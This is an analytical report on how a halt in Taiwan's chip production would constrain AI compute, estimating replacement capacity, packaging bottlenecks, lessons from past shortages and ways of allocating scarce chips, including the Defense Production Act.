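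Even with good yields, engineers would have to adapt Nvidia's chip designs before Samsung or Intel could make them. They would have to rebuild each layout under the new foundry's rules for transistors and wiring, find or design new versions of the circuits that connect to memory and other chips, and recheck speed and power use. The foundry then makes masks, the patterned plates used to project the circuits onto the wafer, and takes about three months to produce the first wafers. Engineers test the result, fix the errors and often need another round of masks and wafers. Finally, they stress-test the chips for weeks or months to check that they will last in a data center.

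In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei estimated that the whole process of adopting a new foundry takes about five years. That includes preparing the production capacity and ramping it up, so moving a design to a line that already runs should take less time, perhaps two years in an emergency. Companies that already had a version under way at Samsung or Intel would finish sooner. Other companies' ported chips would start to add much to supply only in the second half of a three-year halt.

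### New fabs

Epoch AI has studied how long new factories would take, though its purpose was to find out how long AI companies must wait for more computing power as their purchases grow. It estimated the following lead times.

| Way of adding computing power | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Buying chips | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
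| Significantly upgrading a fab | about 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

An upgrade means filling an existing fab with the latest equipment. The equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and installing it and raising the yield takes most of the remaining time. For a new fab, Epoch AI started from construction times of about three years for TSMC in Arizona and 2.5 years for American fabs between 2010 and 2020. Permits and preparation add to that time. American environmental reviews took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects the current government to be much less strict. The estimate runs from when investors credibly commit to the project to somewhere between the first chips and full production, so both its start and end points are somewhat vague.

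TSMC's own figures are similar. Wei told analysts in April 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production, or three to five years in total. Downing (2026) describes a more recent example in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. TSMC filed the plan in November 2026 and budgeted most of the equipment spending for 2030. That schedule reflects expected demand as well as physical limits, so an emergency project could be faster.

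If the halt began in December 2026, a fab started in response would produce little before 2030. So in a three-year halt, nearly all replacement dies would have to come from buildings that already exist or are well under construction, and new fabs would matter mainly if Taiwan's output never returned.

### Packaging, substrates and servers

TSMC's CoWoS process places the processor dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. Epoch AI notes that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the dies and the memory. According to Wei, packaging capacity was already so tight in July 2026 that it was limiting the growth of TSMC's customers.

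Epoch AI puts TSMC's average CoWoS capacity in 2026 at around 85,000 wafers a month. If AI chips took 80 to 85 percent of that, as they did in late 2025, they used about 70,000 packaging wafers a month. This equals the number of logic wafers only by coincidence. TrendForce's capacity figures are higher, but using them would raise both the amount lost and the amount needed.

TSMC began early work on its first packaging fab in Arizona in 2026, and GeekRadar reports that the company hasn't said which products the fab will handle or when. DIGITIMES reports that TSMC now plans three or four packaging fabs there, up from two. None of them would help much before 2029, when TSMC aims to have CoWoS packaging in Arizona.

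The best alternative is probably Intel's EMIB, which connects dies through small silicon bridges set into the substrate instead of a large interposer. Intel does this work in the United States and Malaysia. Wei said in July that the technology looked good, judging by press reports, and that TSMC would welcome the extra capacity. But moving a chip from CoWoS to EMIB means redesigning and requalifying the package, which could take a year or more. The largest packages would be even harder to move. Wei said in October that, as far as he knew, only TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the area a lithography machine can expose at once.

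Packaging capacity can grow faster than fabrication capacity because it needs neither EUV machines nor a fab costing tens of billions of dollars. TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 38,000 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. But TSMC had experienced staff and established suppliers, and a company starting with little of either would be slower, at least in its first year.

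The finished package sits on a substrate, a small multilayer circuit board that connects the chip to the rest of the server. Japanese and Taiwanese companies make many of the most advanced substrates, so losing Taiwan would cut the supply. Producers in Japan, South Korea and Austria could expand their output. Since far fewer AI chips would need substrates during a halt, the remaining producers could probably keep up if they gave AI chips priority over PC and phone chips.

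Server assembly would recover sooner. Mexico already supplies about as many servers to the United States as Taiwan does, and assembly plants need workers and parts more than rare machines. A few missing parts could delay shipments for months, but a three-year delay seems unlikely, especially when replacement chips arrive at a small fraction of the old rate.

### Finding the tightest limit

Because each AI chip needs every component, the scarcest one sets total output. For each component, divide the monthly supply outside Taiwan by the amount that pre-halt production used. The smallest result is the share of pre-halt output that the surviving factories could achieve:

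output = min(dies, packaging, memory, substrates, servers).

HBM and packaging were the scarcest components in Epoch AI's data for 2025, and Epoch AI expects memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027. That ranking can't be assumed to hold if Taiwan stops producing, because the data cover a period when Taiwan was still producing.

During a halt, South Korea's memory makers could still supply over 80 percent of the world's HBM, but most of the packaging lines that use it would be gone. Memory would go from the scarcest component to one with a large surplus. However, some newer HBM depends on TSMC, which makes its base dies (the logic chips at the bottom of each stack) on a 3-nanometer process. Memory makers build the base dies for the previous generation of HBM themselves, so they could fall back on that generation.

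With existing designs, surviving fabs could supply perhaps 10 to 40 percent of the dies that AI chips used in 2026. Packaging plants outside Taiwan could handle maybe 2 to 5 percent at first, which would make packaging the tightest initial limit by a wide margin. There are no good public data on packaging capacity outside Taiwan, but TSMC's share of advanced packaging and the location of the other big packaging firms make a much higher figure unlikely. Epoch AI's data leave out server and networking parts, which need a separate check.

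### What could speed replacement up

Diverting production from phone and PC chips to AI chips would help most in Arizona, where Apple's chips use the same process as Nvidia's. At Samsung and Intel, AI chip designs would still have to fit those companies' processes. This would not add packaging capacity, since phones use little of the type of packaging that AI chips need.

Factories using older processes could also replace some of the output. Nvidia's A100, for example, uses a 7-nanometer process. Older chips need more electricity for the same work, but this would matter less than usual because data centers would have spare power. Most of these chips also need HBM and advanced packaging, however.

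A better way around the bottleneck might be to make AI chips that use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM and need only conventional packaging. Nvidia already sells 4-nanometer Blackwell cards of this kind. They provide less computing power per wafer, and their slower memory and weaker links between cards make them poorly suited to training large models, but they can run many models that are already trained. Factories in Arizona could presumably make the dies for these cards in the first year.

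Money would speed up some steps more than others. Epoch AI notes that xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years is typical, and that companies can apply for permits before they have funding. Memory customers have already offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV machines in them. Governments could speed up permits and cover the risk that a new plant would be unprofitable once Taiwan recovered. AI might also shorten the work of porting designs, but not the months that wafers spend in a fab.

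The largest boost to replacement output could come from equipment meant for Taiwan. TSMC planned capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, with 70 to 80 percent of it for advanced processes. It is building 13 fabs in Taiwan over the next several years and only five or six abroad. If Taiwan could not accept deliveries, toolmakers could send finished machines to Arizona, South Korea or Texas, and the 12- to 18-month wait for equipment might shrink to a few months. This would work only at sites with a clean room ready, and there will be only a handful of those until about 2028.

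### What could slow it down

People would be harder to redirect than machines. SemiAnalysis found that 87 percent of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan. TSMC introduces each new process there because production has to stay close to research and development. It trained many of its first Arizona engineers in Taiwan for a year or more, and still sends Taiwanese staff to speed up construction in Arizona. If thousands of experienced engineers could leave Taiwan, replacement might be much faster than an estimate based on lead times. If almost none could, the Arizona fabs would struggle to start new processes and might have trouble maintaining yield on the current one.

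Small supply failures can also disrupt a fab. In 2025, a power outage at a gas supplier stopped production at TSMC's Arizona fab for several hours and ruined thousands of wafers, according to DIGITIMES. After a halt in Taiwan, the Arizona fab would have to replace many Taiwanese suppliers of chemicals, parts and repairs at once. If TSMC had made a chip's masks in Taiwan, someone would need to make new ones, which would require access to the design files.

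Toolmakers were already short of capacity while Taiwan's factories were running. Wei told reporters in June that equipment makers lacked parts from their own suppliers. In September, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) reported that TSMC was building nearly 20 fabs at once, four to five times its usual number, and had nearly doubled its equipment forecast for 2026 within months. Losing Taiwan would relieve some of this pressure by removing a customer, but it would also cut off the toolmakers' Taiwanese parts, including many of the chips inside their machines. The two effects might roughly cancel out after the first year, but this is very uncertain.

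### A replacement curve for the three-year halt

The following example starts from the three-year halt that began in December 2026. It counts only chips made outside Taiwan and leaves out Huawei's separate supply chain. Each figure is the year's average output as a percentage of output in 2026, when designers sold about 33 million H100-equivalents.

In the fast version, AI companies get two-thirds of the output of a 30,000-wafer-a-month fab in Arizona in the first year and nearly all of it later. The next Arizona fab opens on time. Samsung and Intel add 18,000 wafers a month in the second year and 30,000 in the third, and new 3- and 2-nanometer fabs contribute a little near the end. Packaging capacity outside Taiwan starts at 3,000 wafers a month and reaches 8,000 by the end of the first year, while companies order tools and train staff. Monthly capacity then grows by about 25,000 wafers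 a year, slightly faster than TSMC's did in 2024.

In the slow scenario, the Arizona factories lose suppliers and staff, Apple keeps much of its share, and ported chip designs arrive late. Packaging starts at 1,000 wafers a month and reaches 2,000 at the end of the first year, 8,000 at the end of the second, and 26,000 at the end of the third.

| Share of 2026 output | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
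| Fast: AI dies | 35% | 80% | 130% |
| Fast: packaging | 8% | 30% | 65% |
| **Fast: finished AI chips** | **8%** | **30%** | **65%** |
| Slow: AI dies | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Slow: packaging | 2% | 7% | 25% |
| **Slow: finished AI chips** | **2%** | **7%** | **25%** |

These estimates are judgments based on a few known capacities, and the packaging rows are the least certain. The table excludes chips with ordinary graphics memory, which might add five to ten percentage points a year in the fast version, mostly for inference.

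Over three years, the fast version produces about 34 million H100-equivalents and the slow one about 11 million. Adding the 53 million that existed at the start, and ignoring wear, the total is 88 million or 65 million. On the no-halt path, it would have been 866 million. Replacement raises the world's AI compute after three years from 6 percent of the no-halt path to between 7.5 and 10 percent.

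The gain looks small for such a large effort partly because the no-halt path assumes that sales would have kept growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, 65 percent of 2026 output would be only about 4 percent of what designers would have sold in the third year. If spending on AI chips would have stayed flat instead, the no-halt total would be around 226 million, and the world would have 29 to 39 percent of it, compared with 24 percent without any replacement.

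The example also suggests that emergency spending would do the most good in packaging. If packaging were unlimited and die supply were the constraint, the slow version would end with about 85 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as the fast version produces with limited packaging. The fast version would then reach about 135 million. Packaging lines cost far less than fabs and take less time to build, so even modest spare packaging capacity outside Taiwan before a halt could be worth more than another fab.

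Replacement would matter little in a six-month interruption, because Taiwan would be shipping again before anyone had installed much new equipment. If the loss were permanent and packaging kept growing at the same pace, output would return to its 2026 level during the fourth year in the fast version. The slow version would take about five years, or longer if new fabs were late and the supply of dies became a tighter limit than packaging.

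## Checking the estimate against past hardware shortages

Floods, fires and wars have cut off important electronic parts and materials several times since 2011, and supply often recovered within a year. Recovery is much slower in the replacement curve for Taiwan, where even the fast version reaches only 65 percent of the old output in the third year. Either the curve is too low or the earlier shortages were easier to fix.

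### Damaged factories

In October 2011, floods in Thailand shut the local factories of Western Digital and Toshiba, two of the world's main hard disk makers. Their rival Seagate was not flooded but ran short of components, according to *1TB Hard Drive Prices up 180% in a Month*. *Thai floods expected to hit PC shipments into 2012* (Handley, 2011) put Thailand's share of the world market at about 40 percent.

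Judging by the figures in Supply Chain HQ's *Hard disk drive prices will remain high until 2014* (2012), world shipments of hard drives fell 29 percent, from 173 million in the third quarter of 2011 to about 123 million in the fourth. They recovered to 145 million and then 159 million over the next two quarters, and the research firm IHS expected them to pass their old level in the third quarter of 2012. Compared with steady shipments of 173 million a quarter, the total shortfall was about 92 million drives, or about seven weeks of output.

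Western Digital needed only 46 days to restart. The case study *Crisis management*, based on interviews with the people who ran the recovery, credits it to leadership and staff, plenty of cash, and help from suppliers and other partners. The market as a whole still took about seven months longer to recover.

The average price of a drive rose from $51 to $66, which is also 29 percent. Retail prices rose far more, with one common model up 180 percent in a month. Many PC makers signed long-term contracts at about 20 percent above the old price to secure drives. Substitutes probably helped only a little. *Hard drive prices skyrocketing due to flooding in Thailand* (2011) predicted more demand for solid-state drives, and Enterprise Storage Forum's *Thailand Floods Continue to Impact Storage Market* suggested renting spare storage from cloud companies, which had bought their disks before the floods.

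The March 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan stopped plants that made roughly a quarter of the world's silicon wafers, though most were running again within months. In eWeek's *Thailand Flooding Could Impact Global HDD Production Until Spring 2012*, an analyst predicted that Thailand's floods would do more harm because buyers had less in stock. The supply chain held over 80 days of components when the tsunami struck, but only 28 days of finished hard drives when the floods came, and the flooded factories needed at least 56 days to restart.

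A chip factory can shut down after much less damage than a flood causes. On March 19, 2021, a fire broke out at the Naka, Japan, plant of Renesas, which had about 30 percent of the world market for car microcontrollers. The whole production line stopped, even though the fire burned 5 percent of the clean room on one floor and 2 percent of the building's machines, according to Renesas' *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire (Summary of Updates)* (2021). Other factories could in principle have made about two-thirds of the line's products, but they were already busy and could take over only part of that work immediately.

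Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) reports that the line restarted after four weeks and reached full production after 14, and that the company expected normal shipments about four months after the fire. EMSNow's *Fire at Renesas's 12-Inch Wafer Fab Projected to Exacerbate Tight Supply* reported TrendForce's forecast of three months to full capacity, which was almost exactly right. Toyota and Nissan cut production in the meantime, according to Embedded Computing Design's *Renesas Fire Worse Than Anticipated*.

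### Missing gases

Fabs need neon for the lasers that print many of the patterns on a chip. Ukraine supplied about half of the world's neon before Russia invaded in February 2022, according to *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors* (DeCarlo and Goodman, 2022). *Neon gas crisis threatens world's chip supplies* (TechCentral, 2022) reported that by March 11 the two leading Ukrainian producers, which made 45 to 54 percent of the neon pure enough for chips, had stopped work. The price of neon in China rose almost ninefold in three weeks, according to *War in Ukraine inflates price of neon for chip-making* (Che).

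This was a larger loss than the hard disk industry had suffered, yet a year later SPIE's *Noble gases and the shock of war* described higher costs and rearranged supply chains, with no mention of idle fabs. Stockpiles covered the first weeks or months. Nobody seems to know how large they were. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of three to four weeks, while JRC's *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), from the European Commission's research service, found figures from one to 12 months. Laser makers then adjusted software and processes to cut neon use by 25 to 70 percent, and recycled more of the gas. China, which already made about 30 percent of the world's neon, was another source.

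New suppliers would have been too slow to help at first. JRC puts the time to add capacity at one to three years, and DeCarlo and Goodman report that a chipmaker may need another three to 18 months to qualify a new source. Neon prices had also jumped earlier, reportedly rising more than 600 percent after Russia occupied Crimea in 2014. The average value of Ukraine's rare-gas exports rose from $51 per cubic meter in 2014 to $174 in 2015, then fell to $67 by 2017. Some chipmakers found other suppliers, but in 2022 the United States still got nearly all of its chip-grade neon from Ukraine.

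The war on Iran in 2026 tested Taiwan's own fabs. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked 20 percent of the world's liquefied natural gas and about 30 percent of its helium, which fabs use to cool wafers. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025. Helium spot prices rose 40 to 100 percent almost immediately, according to The Asia Group's *AI & Data Centers* (2026), and natural gas prices in Europe and Asia rose about 70 percent.

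In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) judged that chip production would probably be fine. Chipmakers could outbid other users of helium, and electricity cost TSMC less than 3 percent of its revenue, so power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs. The danger to investment was greater, because Gulf states put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI and a long closure would cut the oil and gas income that funds this. But Epoch AI called these investments "significant, but not critical", since they make up a small part of all AI spending.

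The forecast for chips has held up. In November, a chemist said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant, although the Qatari supply was still missing. The world started with 15 percent more helium than it needed, according to Scientific American, so the real gap was perhaps half as large as it looked. By July, the United States had become the main source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026). Taiwan's big fabs also recycle 80 to 90 percent of their helium, according to 三立新聞網's *美將氦氣列為關鍵材料 恐收緊出口！台灣「1技術」免驚*.

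### Shortages caused by demand

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 came mostly from a surge in demand, made worse by accidents like the Renesas fire. Chipmakers processed a record amount of silicon in 2021, 14 percent more than in 2020, even as carmakers and appliance makers ran short of chips. Better use of existing fabs could only raise output so much, and JRC put the wait for new capacity at 18 to 24 months, close to the two years that Epoch AI allows for upgrading a fab.

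AI companies caused the next big shortage. By late 2026, their orders and other supply agreements tied up about half of the world's capacity for memory and storage chips, according to figures from the research firm IDC in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). The cost of these chips had risen more than 300 percent in the year to August, according to IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). The table gives IDC's December forecasts for the products hurt by the shortage.

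| | Shipments, 2026 | Average price, 2026 | Shipments, 2027 | Average price, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | −14% | +29% | −13% | +17% |
| PCs | −14% | +20% (first three quarters) | −11% | +16% |

PC shipments fell most sharply late in 2026. In the first three quarters, they were only 7 percent lower than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026). In October, *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent* (Hale, 2026) reported a fall of 20 percent in 12 months. IDC's full-year forecast implies a drop of about a third in the last quarter, when IDC expects prices to be 35 percent higher than a year before.

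The memory shortage also indicates how fast an industry can expand. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron still have all their factories and staff, and prices are high enough to make almost any expansion worthwhile. Yet the shortage began in late 2025, and IDC expects no relief until the second half of 2028. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, adds that PC sales might not rebound even if demand for AI cooled.

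### What the shortages have in common

In most of these cases, inventories hid the damage at first, and they would again. The AI chips already made but not yet running equal more than four months of sales at late-2026 rates, so AI companies could still report growing capacity for a while after the fabs stopped. Anyone judging a halt by its first few months would probably underestimate the damage.

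Buyers also tend to order more than they need. Tom's Hardware suggested in 2022 that fear of a neon shortage might alone lead companies to stockpile. Governments do something similar. Russia restricted helium exports in April 2026 (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China temporarily banned them in July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*). So a shortage looks larger in order books than it is, and hoarding can make it worse. After a halt in Taiwan, hoarding could matter most for cheap server parts, because one company's stockpile of connectors might leave another company's chips idle.

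Prices usually rise by more than output falls, but the size of the rise varies widely. Hard disks are an exception when measured by their average price, which included long-term contracts. Neon's price rose by far more than its output fell, partly because neon is such a small part of a chipmaker's costs. The American market for the laser gas that contains it was worth about $40 million a year, so a chipmaker could pay ten times the old price with little effect on its total costs. AI chips are a large part of their buyers' costs, so neon is a poor guide to how much AI chip prices would rise in a halt.

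Large buyers generally do better in a shortage. In 2011, IDC expected even the biggest PC makers to run short of disks but thought they could gain market share, according to CDRinfo's *Thai Floods Expected To Hurt PCs In 2012*. In August 2026, IDC forecast that shipments would fall 24 percent for Android phones that year and 1 percent for iPhones. Apple's buying power explains part of the difference, but people who buy expensive phones also mind a price rise less. The next section considers who would get AI chips first.

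The six-month interruption also assumes that Taiwan returns to full output as soon as its factories restart. If output instead recovered the way hard disk production did, with 84 percent of normal output in the first quarter and 92 percent in the second, the world would lose about three more weeks of Taiwan's production. That is a small correction, but fabs that had lost power without warning might do worse.

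### Where the comparison breaks down

The size of the loss makes the biggest difference. If a share *s* of supply disappears, the remaining producers must grow by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*)

to replace it, and this factor shoots up as *s* approaches 1.

| Shock | Supply lost | Growth needed from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disks, 2011 | 29% | 1.4-fold |
| Helium, 2026 | about 30% | 1.4-fold |
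| Neon, 2022 | about 50% | 2-fold |
| AI chip packaging, if Taiwan stopped | 95–98% | 20- to 50-fold |

Extra shifts, spare capacity and more economical use of materials can close a 1.4-fold gap and, with luck, a twofold one. In the neon shortage, a laser that used half as much gas made up for the entire loss of Ukraine's supply. No comparable measure would close a 20-fold gap in packaging.

In these earlier shortages, rivals' products were also similar enough to substitute for one another. Neon from China is chemically identical to neon from Ukraine, and a PC maker can easily replace a Western Digital disk with a Seagate one. Nvidia would need months or years to rework its designs for Samsung or Intel. Western Digital and Renesas also still had their engineers and suppliers when they began repairs, whereas most of TSMC's staff might be unable to work or to leave Taiwan.

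The helium episode is the easiest to misread. Taiwan's fabs survived it because American helium could still reach them and they could afford it, so it doesn't show that they could survive being cut off from a vital input. In a blockade, ships might not get through at any price.

AI companies' success in the memory shortage is also misleading. They got their memory by outbidding phone and PC makers, but in a halt they would have hardly any such buyers to outbid for packaging. The memory shortage is still a fair guide to dies and ordinary server parts.

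All of these differences make past shortages too optimistic a guide. But past shortages may be too pessimistic a guide to how much money would go into new production. JRC notes that companies may not invest in new gas production if they think a shortage is temporary, and the neon market is tiny. Losing Taiwan would bring in money from governments and some of the richest companies in the world. Companies could still hesitate, and on a larger scale, because a company deciding whether to build a packaging plant in the first year of a halt wouldn't know whether Taiwan's factories would be running again before the plant opened.

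The quick recoveries came mainly from repairing the factories that had stopped, so they are relevant to the six-month interruption and perhaps to a longer halt that left the fabs nearly intact. If the world has to build replacement factories, better comparisons are the 18 to 24 months for new chip capacity in 2021, one to three years for neon and nearly three years for memory. Even those times are for expanding an industry that was still running. They are consistent with the replacement curve, which has almost no replacement in the first year, but they make its fast version look somewhat optimistic. The best single guess for the third year is therefore probably in the lower half of the 25 to 65 percent range.

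## Deciding who gets the scarce chips

During a halt, an AI company could get much more computing power only by taking it from someone else. Several leading developers rent most of their chips, so who got them would depend on the owners' decisions as well as on who could pay the most.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad.

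Chip use is distributed quite differently from chip ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they run on. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The table gives estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column shows each estimate as a share of the 12 million to 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running then.

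| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4–5% |
| All five | 6.1 | | 38–51% |

The rest went to smaller developers, to companies running freely downloadable models, and to other kinds of AI, such as video generation and the recommender systems that choose posts and ads.

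OpenAI and Anthropic have gained since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimates in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that the two companies are taking about 30 percent of the compute added in 2026. If running compute grew from 16 million to 42 million H100-equivalents during the year, 30 percent of the increase is about 8 million H100-equivalents. The two companies would then have around 11 million, or a quarter of the world total.

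### How far one developer could outbid the rest

OpenAI's part of this is probably between 5.5 million and 7 million. The lower figure splits the two companies' gains equally, and the higher one assumes that OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold again, as Epoch AI expected in May. At 6 million, OpenAI would have a seventh of the 42 million, so its compute could grow sevenfold at most while the total stayed fixed. More generally, a developer with a share *s* of the total that wins a fraction *f* of everyone else's chips grows by a factor of

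1 + *f* × (1 − *s*) / *s*.

The next table applies this to OpenAI alone and to the five largest developers together, assuming those five now use about half of all running compute.

| Fraction of other users' chips won | OpenAI's growth | Time this would take at fourfold growth a year | Growth of the five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6-fold | 4 months | 1.1-fold |
| 25% | 2.5-fold | 8 months | 1.25-fold |
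| 50% | 4-fold | 12 months | 1.5-fold |
| 100% | 7-fold | 17 months | 2-fold |

So one rich developer could keep growing for a while as if nothing had happened, but the leading developers couldn't all do it.

Even 10 percent, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents, would be hard to get. That is about twelve times the size of Colossus 1, the data center Anthropic rented from xAI in May. Much of the world's compute is committed under multi-year contracts. Anthropic alone signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. A developer can buy out another tenant's contract, but the tenant would know what it was worth and would price it accordingly.

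Some owners would also refuse to rent out chips that earn them a lot. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought that about half of Meta's AI compute ran its recommender systems. Epoch AI suggests that improvements to those systems could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta.

Power would be less of an obstacle than usual, since a developer could rent chips that are already installed. But those chips would be spread across many buildings, and a large training run needs thousands of chips with very fast links between them. Many would also be a poor fit for the developer's software, because code written for Nvidia's GPUs needs work before it runs well on TPUs. A developer might get around these problems by moving inference onto the scattered chips and keeping its best clusters for training.

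AI labs would also need enough money to outbid other buyers. Patel estimates that rented compute usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt of data center capacity, and thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70 percent of the world's compute in 2028. Doubling OpenAI's fleet would take at least another 5,000 megawatts, which would cost $125 billion to $250 billion a year at those prices. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. However, Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt, so bids at the lower end of the range could still pay for themselves.

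With all these obstacles, a determined leader might win 10 to 25 percent of other users' chips in the first year or so, equal to four to eight months of its normal growth. That range is a judgment and assumes the halt starts now. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. If the halt began then, the two together could not double their computing power even by taking all the rest.

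### Price, contracts and owners' own labs

One advantage of selling chips to the highest bidder is that it already works. xAI had more computing power than it could turn into revenue and Anthropic had too little, so they made a deal without any official having to decide whose work mattered more. But Patel points out that a developer that holds back its best models for safety reasons earns less per megawatt, so it can't bid as much.

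High prices would hurt users whose work is valuable but earns little. Congress approved $30 million in fiscal 2026 for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American scientists access to computing power, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. At the 2025 price of about $11,400 per H100 per year, that would rent about 2,600 H100s for a year, less than a hundredth of one percent of the compute now running. If a halt in Taiwan's chip production tripled the price, it would rent fewer than 900.

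At first, existing contracts would determine who gets chips in most cases. They let hospitals, banks and developers plan, and nobody has to negotiate during a crisis. But they also preserve whatever pattern of use existed when the fabs stopped, and they cover fewer cases as they expire.

Orders for new chips are a less reliable guide to demand than contracts for chips already in use. According to CNAS, customers double-booked chips during the pandemic shortage, and manufacturers who expanded to meet those orders ended up with excess capacity and heavy losses. If suppliers filled the same percentage of every order during a halt, customers would inflate their orders again. Rationing by past purchases avoids this but shuts out new companies. TSMC already does something similar, reserving capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple even when others would pay more.

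Cloud owners might also keep chips for their own labs, and they could move them faster than any market or government could. Google had roughly 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, of which DeepMind used about 1.6 million. Giving DeepMind all of them would have multiplied its compute by 2.5, but Google would have had to break its contracts with cloud customers and give up AI in search and advertising, so the realistic figure is much lower. As contracts expired, though, Google could decline to renew them, and Anthropic and OpenAI would have few other places to go. The danger is that a few cloud owners would decide which of their competitors survived.

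### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The U.S. government could override both prices and contracts through the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I of the Act gives the government a priority power, to move certain orders to the front of a supplier's queue, and an allocation power, to control how materials, services and facilities are distributed. The Commerce Department holds these powers for most industrial goods, according to Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026).

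If the government needs AI servers to keep the power grid running, an authorized agency can place a "rated" order with a server maker. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026) explains that the supplier must normally accept the order and deliver it on time, even if that delays earlier unrated orders. The supplier then passes the rating on to the companies that make its parts, and they must do the same. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, there are two ratings, with DX orders taking priority over DO orders and both taking priority over unrated orders.

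Contracts between private companies can also carry a rating, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024). "National defense" also covers emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, under the federal procurement rules in *Priorities and Allocations*.

These orders probably apply to cloud services. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government regularly uses the priority power for software and IT services. The regulation excludes some communications services, and a company may normally reject an order for a service it doesn't provide. Amazon already rents out AI chips, so it would have little ground to refuse. Meta has no cloud division and could argue that it doesn't sell computing time, although the Commerce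 Department can override such refusals.

Ordering Google to rent TPUs to a rival would be much harder to defend. That would require the allocation power, which the government used to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War but has rarely used since. *Defense Production Act* (Russell, 2025), testimony from the Government Accountability Office, reports more than 2.5 million priority ratings from 2018 to 2024 and one allocation order, for protective equipment and other medical supplies during the pandemic. Rozenshtein thinks courts might resist broad new uses of the Act, but its text is sweeping enough that nobody can be sure.

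The Act also binds only companies in the United States, so it could apply to TSMC's fab in Arizona but not to a packaging plant in Malaysia. Its original powers to seize property and set prices expired in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A rated order could therefore give a hospital priority for computing without making the price affordable.

The remaining powers also need regular renewal, and they lapsed in October and November 2025. Most were due to expire again on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The stopgap spending bill included an extension (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), and President Trump used the Act in October to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). But funding under the stopgap law runs only to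 December 11, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports. If the Act's extension ends the same day, the government could lack its main tool in a halt that began in mid-December.

### Export limits and reserves

Export limits would add little to the computing power available in the United States. The country could keep every new chip made on its soil, and CNAS argues that each chip sent to China is one fewer for American companies. Current rules already bar exports of the most powerful chips to China, though those up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 have been eligible for case-by-case licenses since January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China*. But factories outside Taiwan would make only about 0.7 million to 2.7 million H100-equivalents in the first year of a halt, or 1 to 5 percent of the chips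 that already exist, and an export ban can't bring back chips that have already left.

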